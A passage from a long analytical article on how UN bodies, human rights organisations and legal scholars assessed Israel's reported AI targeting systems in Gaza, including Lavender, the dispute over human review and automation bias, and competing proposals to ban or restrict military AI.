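The rapporteurs also condemned strikes on "power targets", large residential and public buildings that they said Israel had apparently bombed to shock the population. One of +972's sources said that the army evacuated high-rises before toppling them "just to cause destruction", and considered this worse than bombing junior militants at home. If that account is accurate, it supports the charge of domicide better than anything about Lavender does, because the army would have meant to destroy the buildings. The rapporteurs partly attributed both the deaths and the lost homes to AI, but the two may have had quite different causes, since demolishing an evacuated tower may kill nobody and bombing a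 small house can kill a whole family.

### Later UN findings

Another UN body, the Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices, took up the subject in September 2024. The committee, whose members were then Malaysia, Senegal and Sri Lanka, has reported to the General Assembly since 1968 and is separate from the Human Rights Council's Commission of Inquiry. In its *Report of the Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices* (2024), the committee expressed profound concern about deaths "apparently caused" by AI-enhanced targeting. It said that this approach "systematically disregards" Israel's duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

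The committee based its account of the systems on what it called "credible media reports", including three +972 articles and the Guardian's story, which used the same six officers. It also cited the rapporteurs' April statement, which had depended on the press reports being true. These sources largely trace back to the same testimony. In a later passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced, the committee treated AI-assisted targeting "with minimal human oversight" as a fact.

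A year later, the committee went further in the UN's *Report of the Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices* (2025), saying that AI and surveillance technologies had "proved to be key contributing factors" in civilian casualties. It cited civil society reports, including one by the Palestinian Return Centre, and an Israeli officer's public confirmation in August 2024 that the army used commercial cloud storage and AI services in its operations. The officer's remark is useful evidence about suppliers, but it does not show how analysts approved targets or how many civilians died as a result. The committee also noted that Albanese's 2025 report had raised similar concerns about corporate involvement that extended well beyond technology companies.

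Rajagopal returned to Lavender in his February 2026 report. He repeated the civilian allowances and the figure of 37,000 names, which he gave as "over 37,000" although B. had described 37,000 as the peak. For this account he cited only the April 2024 statement and the original +972 article. In places he kept the word "reportedly", and he said the systems raised "serious concerns" about compliance with the law. But in his summary of Israel's conduct he listed, without qualification, the disproportionate and indiscriminate use of AI to target homes. He had no new evidence about Lavender to justify the change.

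His report does contain newer information about the data available to Israeli intelligence. Unit 8200 reportedly stored millions of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service for use in targeting, until Microsoft ended the unit's access in September 2025. This makes it more credible that Israel carried out the kind of mass surveillance Lavender would need, but does not show that the recordings were used in Lavender. Rajagopal also cited the Commission of Inquiry's September 2025 conclusion that Israel had committed genocide, though not as evidence about AI.

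He recommended that all states stop using AI for targeting in combat. That would rule out even software whose output an analyst checks thoroughly, so it goes further than the narrower reading of Guterres's principle. The evidence about Lavender supports a ban on approving targets without proper review, but it does not show that every use of AI in targeting is unlawful.

Israel did not reply to Rajagopal's request to visit, and it has never admitted the Special Committee to the occupied territories, which is partly why both relied on published reports. The IDF calls the claim that it uses its systems unlawfully "completely false", and says that Hamas tries to hide its military assets among civilians, which would make some homes lawful targets.

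Rajagopal answers in TRT World's *Israel's Gaza home demolitions amount to 'genocide'* that in nearly all cases Israel has given no evidence that the homes it attacked were military objectives. The military justification is weakest for homes that troops demolished after taking control of an area. In his 2026 report, he describes bulldozers clearing neighbourhoods and army units blowing up houses after active fighting had ended. Those demolitions are some of his strongest evidence of domicide, and troops could have carried them out without any targeting software.

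## Human rights organisations and the dispute over human control

The UN experts took their account of Lavender largely from the press, while Human Rights Watch tried to establish how the software worked. The organisation published its assessment on 10 September 2024 as a long set of questions and answers, with a news release.

### The four tools

Human Rights Watch's researchers had no access to the Israeli systems. They used officials' public statements, press reports, and interviews with experts and journalists. They also used what looked like operational data, which they found in May 2024 in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. The military had apparently left it there by mistake. For each of 620 blocks of Gaza, the data gave population figures, civilian movements, the presence of Israeli troops and a running total of attacks. It also included the surnames of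 the largest extended families. The troop positions matched the front line in mid-November 2023.

Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for, but the data resembled press descriptions of a system for monitoring evacuations. In October 2023, Israeli officers had shown journalists a map of Gaza in 620 sections, coloured by how many residents had left. The system tracked more than a million mobile phones. Officers said it helped them decide what the army could do in an area and which weapons it could use.

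Human Rights Watch objected that the system estimated a phone's position from the cell towers it could reach, an imprecise method, and that Israel had cut Gaza's electricity and badly damaged its phone network. The system can't locate a phone with a flat battery, though its owner may still be in the building. Unless the army corrects for this, neighbourhoods will look emptier than they are, and officers will underestimate how many civilians a strike would kill. The population figures on the website also matched census data about ten years old, which would probably be too low for a growing population.

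Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military was using a tool that works like Where's Daddy?, alerting operators when a marked person enters a particular place. It did not explain how it confirmed this and could not establish any other technical details. It argued that a phone is a poor stand-in for a person, since people in a war zone often change phones and numbers. It relied on press reports and articles on the military's website for information about the Gospel, the system that lists buildings. It thought the Gospel probably used the same kind of machine learning as Lavender.

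### The case against Lavender

The researchers' main technical sources on Lavender were a 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Israel's Unit 8200 and a 2021 book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. Human Rights Watch believes the lecture described either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

The lecturer's method is called positive-unlabelled learning. Analysts give an algorithm data on a group of people they believe to be militants and on a much larger population whose status they have not established. The algorithm rates everyone in the larger population by their resemblance to the first group, as the officers said Lavender did. The larger population includes both civilians and undiscovered militants, and the algorithm has no confirmed examples of civilians to learn from.

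This creates a statistical problem. The algorithm can directly learn only how likely a person with certain characteristics is to be on the analysts' list already. That likelihood is the product of two others:

P(listed | characteristics) = P(militant | characteristics) × P(listed | militant, characteristics)

If analysts are equally good at finding every kind of militant, the last term is constant and the ratings rank people correctly. But an agency that intercepts calls will more easily find militants who use phones heavily than those who avoid them. Without a correction, the system will overrate civilians who resemble the militants Israel already knew how to find. Unit 8200 may have corrected for this, but it has not published its method.

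The characteristics themselves can also mislead. Sariel's examples of suspicious signs included being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. A militant's cousin might share a family chat group with him, and after October 2023 the war forced most people in Gaza to move. It is not known whether Lavender used these signs. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to protect people in armed conflict, argues in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that training data can quickly lose its value once fighting begins, because people's behaviour changes.

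Human Rights Watch is concerned that the army's choice of whom to label as militants could bias Lavender. In the West Bank, Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and detained people for belonging to them. If the army used similarly broad definitions to train Lavender, the system would learn to find people who resemble civilians. The officers said the training data included Internal Security Ministry employees, which suggests that something like this happened.

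Even a good system would produce many errors, because most people in Gaza are not fighters. In the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), the American legal scholar Michael Schmitt puts Hamas's military wing at 30,000 to 40,000 members when the war began. Suppose there were 40,000 militants among 2.3 million people, and a system found 90% of them while wrongly marking 1% of everyone else. It would list 36,000 people correctly and 22,600 wrongly, so 39% of its list would be wrong. Lavender's reported 10% error rate on 37,000 names would mean that it wrongly marked about one in every 600 non-members, a much lower rate than the 1% in this example.

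A high rating does not make someone a lawful target. Under the law of armed conflict, a person's status as a target depends on whether they belong to an armed group's fighting forces or are directly taking part in hostilities, and people are presumed to be civilians. "Terrorist" is not a category in this law, and someone affiliated with Hamas may work for its civilian government. The IDF says its procedures use the correct legal test. A rating could give an analyst a reason to investigate, but the analyst would still have to apply that test and a commander would have to consider precautions and proportionality.

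Some of Human Rights Watch's arguments go too far. It calls the algorithm's criteria "technically impossible to scrutinize", but an army can test a system's results against people whose status it has independently established, as Israeli intelligence staff reportedly did with a sample. Outsiders cannot do this because Israel has not given them access. Human Rights Watch also objects that labelling someone a terrorist could expose them to attack without the evidence a criminal case requires. That is a good objection to an arrest, but an army may lawfully attack an enemy fighter without proving any crime.

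Human Rights Watch's main legal conclusion was that Israeli forces violated the laws of war if they acted on the tools' recommendations without enough scrutiny or other information, "as has been reported", and harmed civilians. War crimes would also require criminal intent. The organisation could not document when or where the military had used the tools, or what other intelligence it had combined with them. The questions and answers state that the tools "use faulty data", whereas the news release, *Gaza*, states that they "appear to rely" on it, wording that fits the evidence better.

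Human Rights Watch sent the IDF detailed questions on 13 May 2024. The IDF published its general paper on Lavender and the Gospel five weeks later, but had not answered the questions by September. Human Rights Watch called for impartial investigations into whether the tools had unlawfully contributed to deaths and destruction, and said that no targeting decision should rest solely on a machine-learning recommendation. The IDF's stated policy already forbids such decisions, so an investigation would need to establish whether officers followed it.

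### Ban the systems, restrict them or enforce existing law

In *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence*, the digital rights organisation Access Now argues for a ban on the grounds that systems like Lavender cause harm both when they fail and when they work as intended. Part of the problem with failure, it argues, is that the error rate is hard to measure, because the army must already know who belongs to Hamas, which is often what it is trying to find out. It also argues that even an accurate system helps an army kill on a larger scale while making its choices look objective, an objection that better data would not answer.

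Access Now's evidence for what Israel intended is weaker. It quotes an IDF spokesman's remark about focusing on "maximum damage", but he was describing the bombing in the first days of the war, and the remark is little evidence of why the army built its software. An army with the same aim could work from lists that analysts compiled by hand. A ban on Lavender might slow such a campaign, but it would not change the rules on whom the army may kill or how many civilians may die with them.

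Amnesty International first focused on the companies that supply the technology. Its researcher Matt Mahmoudi told +972 Magazine in April 2024 that they risked being found guilty of aiding and abetting serious crimes. On 16 June 2026 the organisation published *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare*, whose signatories called on states to stop using AI in military targeting. They denied that a "human in the loop", a person who must approve the system's output, could currently make these systems safe. They also asked states to stop exporting AI for choosing human targets, but would allow exports of AI for non-lethal military decisions once accountability and meaningful human control were possible.

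The ICRC would allow armies to use decision-support systems under strict conditions. In its April 2025 submission, which discusses military AI in general and does not name Lavender, it recommends that users check a system's output against all other reasonably available intelligence. It also recommends that armies slow down at some points to leave time for thought, review attacks afterwards and suspend systems that prove unreliable. The ICRC accepts that AI can help protect civilians, for instance by tracking where they are or by helping planners choose a less destructive weapon.

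Others put more weight on the people in command. Zach Campbell, who led Human Rights Watch's public comments on the tools, told +972 in April 2024 that the technology was problematic but that how an army uses it is a matter of "human decisions". David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, went further. He said in The National's *Israel’s AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because humans had the wrong rules, "not because the machines are malfunctioning". The two explanations overlap in the officers' account, in which the software made mistakes and the army adopted a rule that let them through.

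Concentrating on commanders can also leave out the engineers. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, points out that somebody had to decide whom to label a "Hamas operative" in the training data and that 90% accuracy was good enough. An inquiry into individual strikes might never examine those decisions, which affected thousands of people before any analyst opened a file.

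If the officers described events accurately, none of these organisations would accept what the army did. They disagree about careful use of such a system, which the ICRC would allow and the signatories of the joint statement would stop.

### Why the rules for autonomous weapons do not cover Lavender

Human Rights Watch has long campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons, but it accepts that the four Israeli tools are not autonomous weapons, because a person separately decides whether to attack. The ICRC also wants new binding rules for autonomous weapons, including a ban on those that target people, but it offers only preliminary recommendations for decision-support systems.

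The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems depends on whether a person makes the decision to attack, not on how well that person makes it. Suppose one of each uses the same software to identify militants. The weapon fires by itself, while the decision-support system displays a name that an officer approves without looking at the evidence. A civilian whom the software has misidentified is in the same danger from both. The officer's approval protects that civilian only if the officer has the information, time and authority to reject the name.

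A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover an officer who approves names automatically, although existing law still does. The ICRC argues that states must legally review decision-support systems that influence how they use weapons, as they would review a new weapon. Klonowska adds that armies can easily connect and repurpose software, which in practice blurs the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. The ICRC therefore wants to forbid armies from feeding a decision-support system's recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.

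"Decision support" is a broad term. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), an article on military uses of AI, separates systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate or recommend targets. Lavender belongs to the first group as the IDF describes it, and to the second as the officers describe it. An analyst who already suspects someone and searches a database for more evidence has a reason for suspicion that did not come from the software. When analysts instead receive a name because the software rated it highly, they have no such reason and need to look for independent evidence, which they have little chance of finding in a 20-second review.

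### The argument over human review

Schmitt gives the fullest legal defence of the systems. He writes that he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel uses them, and his description of Lavender follows the IDF's. He argues that analysts can overlook important intelligence when there is too much of it, and that this contributes to mistaken attacks. A tool that gathers everything known about a suspect can reveal that an address is out of date or that two sources disagree, and can give analysts time to examine the person more carefully. Schmitt suggests that failing to use such a tool might sometimes breach the duty to take precautions.

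The IDF likewise told the Washington Post, in a statement carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. This is plausible for some strikes, but the IDF gave no figures to support the claim.

In *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (2025), an analysis for the British think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia agrees that AI could make targeting more accurate but argues that the result depends on how an army trains, tests and uses its models. A low enough threshold for marking someone could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. An army also needs to learn from its strikes, and Sylvia notes +972's report that the Israeli army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. If so, it gave up a way to discover that it had killed the wrong man and correct the model.

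Sylvia concludes that Israel used AI to speed up and expand its targeting. The number of targets supports this, but judging how carefully analysts reviewed each one would also require knowing how many analysts there were and what they did.

Schmitt also argues that critics have taken the 20-second check out of context, because professional armies verify targets in several steps. This answers them only if another step re-examined whether the target was a fighter. According to the officers, the only step that followed for junior targets was an assessment of civilian harm, which would not correct a mistake about whether the target was a fighter. Schmitt himself calls reports that staff accepted the systems' output without further assessment "especially troubling".

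Checking a target's sex does not show whether he is a fighter. Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher at Leiden University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that such a check can never satisfy the principle of distinction. It catches a mistake only when the person marked is a woman, so it would miss the error if Lavender wrongly marked a male police officer or a man with a militant's old phone.

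With enough trained staff, the army could have reviewed the names more thoroughly, but it would have had to bomb more slowly. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, 50 analysts working 40 hours a week would need about nine weeks. B., the officer who gave the 20-second figure, described doing dozens of checks a day, which would take well under an hour at that speed. Unless B. had many other duties, the checks were probably short because the army required so little checking.

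The Israeli air force said it hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war, or 36 an hour. Writing in Opinio Juris, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott guessed that about ten military lawyers were available at any time and thought it implausible that they could review so many targets properly. Ten lawyers could have given each target almost 17 minutes of one lawyer's time, which is rushed but much longer than the reported 20 seconds. In a comment on the article, Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that the law does not require a lawyer to review every target, especially in a war on this scale. Elliott answered that no Israeli troops were fighting in Gaza yet, so many of the strikes could have waited. These strikes came before the blanket approval of Lavender's lists, so they are evidence only of haste in general.

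Critics also point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The ICRC warns that it is stronger under pressure and can turn a commander into a "human rubber stamp". Schmitt replies that soldiers often trust their own instincts more than they trust a machine, and that commanders dislike giving up control. An army's procedures can strengthen either tendency. Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar who defends the army's process, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets the systems propose. According to Klonowska, Mimran also accepts that people are more likely to approve them under pressure.

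Israel has not published how often analysts rejected Lavender's names, a figure that would help to settle the dispute over human control. If about 10% of the names were wrong, careful analysts should have rejected roughly one in ten, and more when the army lowered the threshold. A rate close to zero would suggest that they were approving names automatically.

### What Human Rights Watch asked of states in 2026

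By June 2026, when states met in Geneva for informal UN talks on military AI, Human Rights Watch was asking for much more than it had in 2024. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the talks, it called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It also wanted states to disclose how their militaries use AI when they use force. The briefing leaves autonomous weapons to the separate campaign for a treaty.

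Unlike Access Now's ban, the moratorium Human Rights Watch wants would end once states met several conditions. They would have to stop using data that is unreliable or was gathered in violation of human rights, and ensure that systems are predictable and that people can trace how a system reached a result. Human control would also have to be meaningful at the speed and scale of the operation, so a system must not produce more output than its users can properly consider.

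In 2024 Human Rights Watch opposed decisions based "solely" on machine learning, and it has now dropped that word. The new wording still leaves a gap, because a government could say that AI was only one of several sources and so not "the basis" for an attack. Israel already makes a similar claim about Lavender.

The briefing's argument about time pressure is stronger. The law requires only feasible precautions, and an army under fire may have little time to check a target. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use AI to speed up its own attacks and then cite a lack of time as an excuse. This argument fits the strikes the officers described well, because a junior militant asleep at home rarely has to be attacked within minutes. Schmitt is right that the pace of fighting affects what is reasonable, but that better justifies a strike on a rocket launcher about to fire.

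Human Rights Watch uses Lavender as an example of automation bias, but offers no new evidence about the system. It writes that "intelligence officers" reportedly carried out 20-second reviews, although the figure came from one officer. Its case for new rules now also draws on other wars, including the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, in which US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, together with Anthropic's Claude model, to identify priority targets. Human Rights Watch also wants states to develop common practices for testing such systems, reviewing their legality and auditing their use, and to give victims a way to seek redress.
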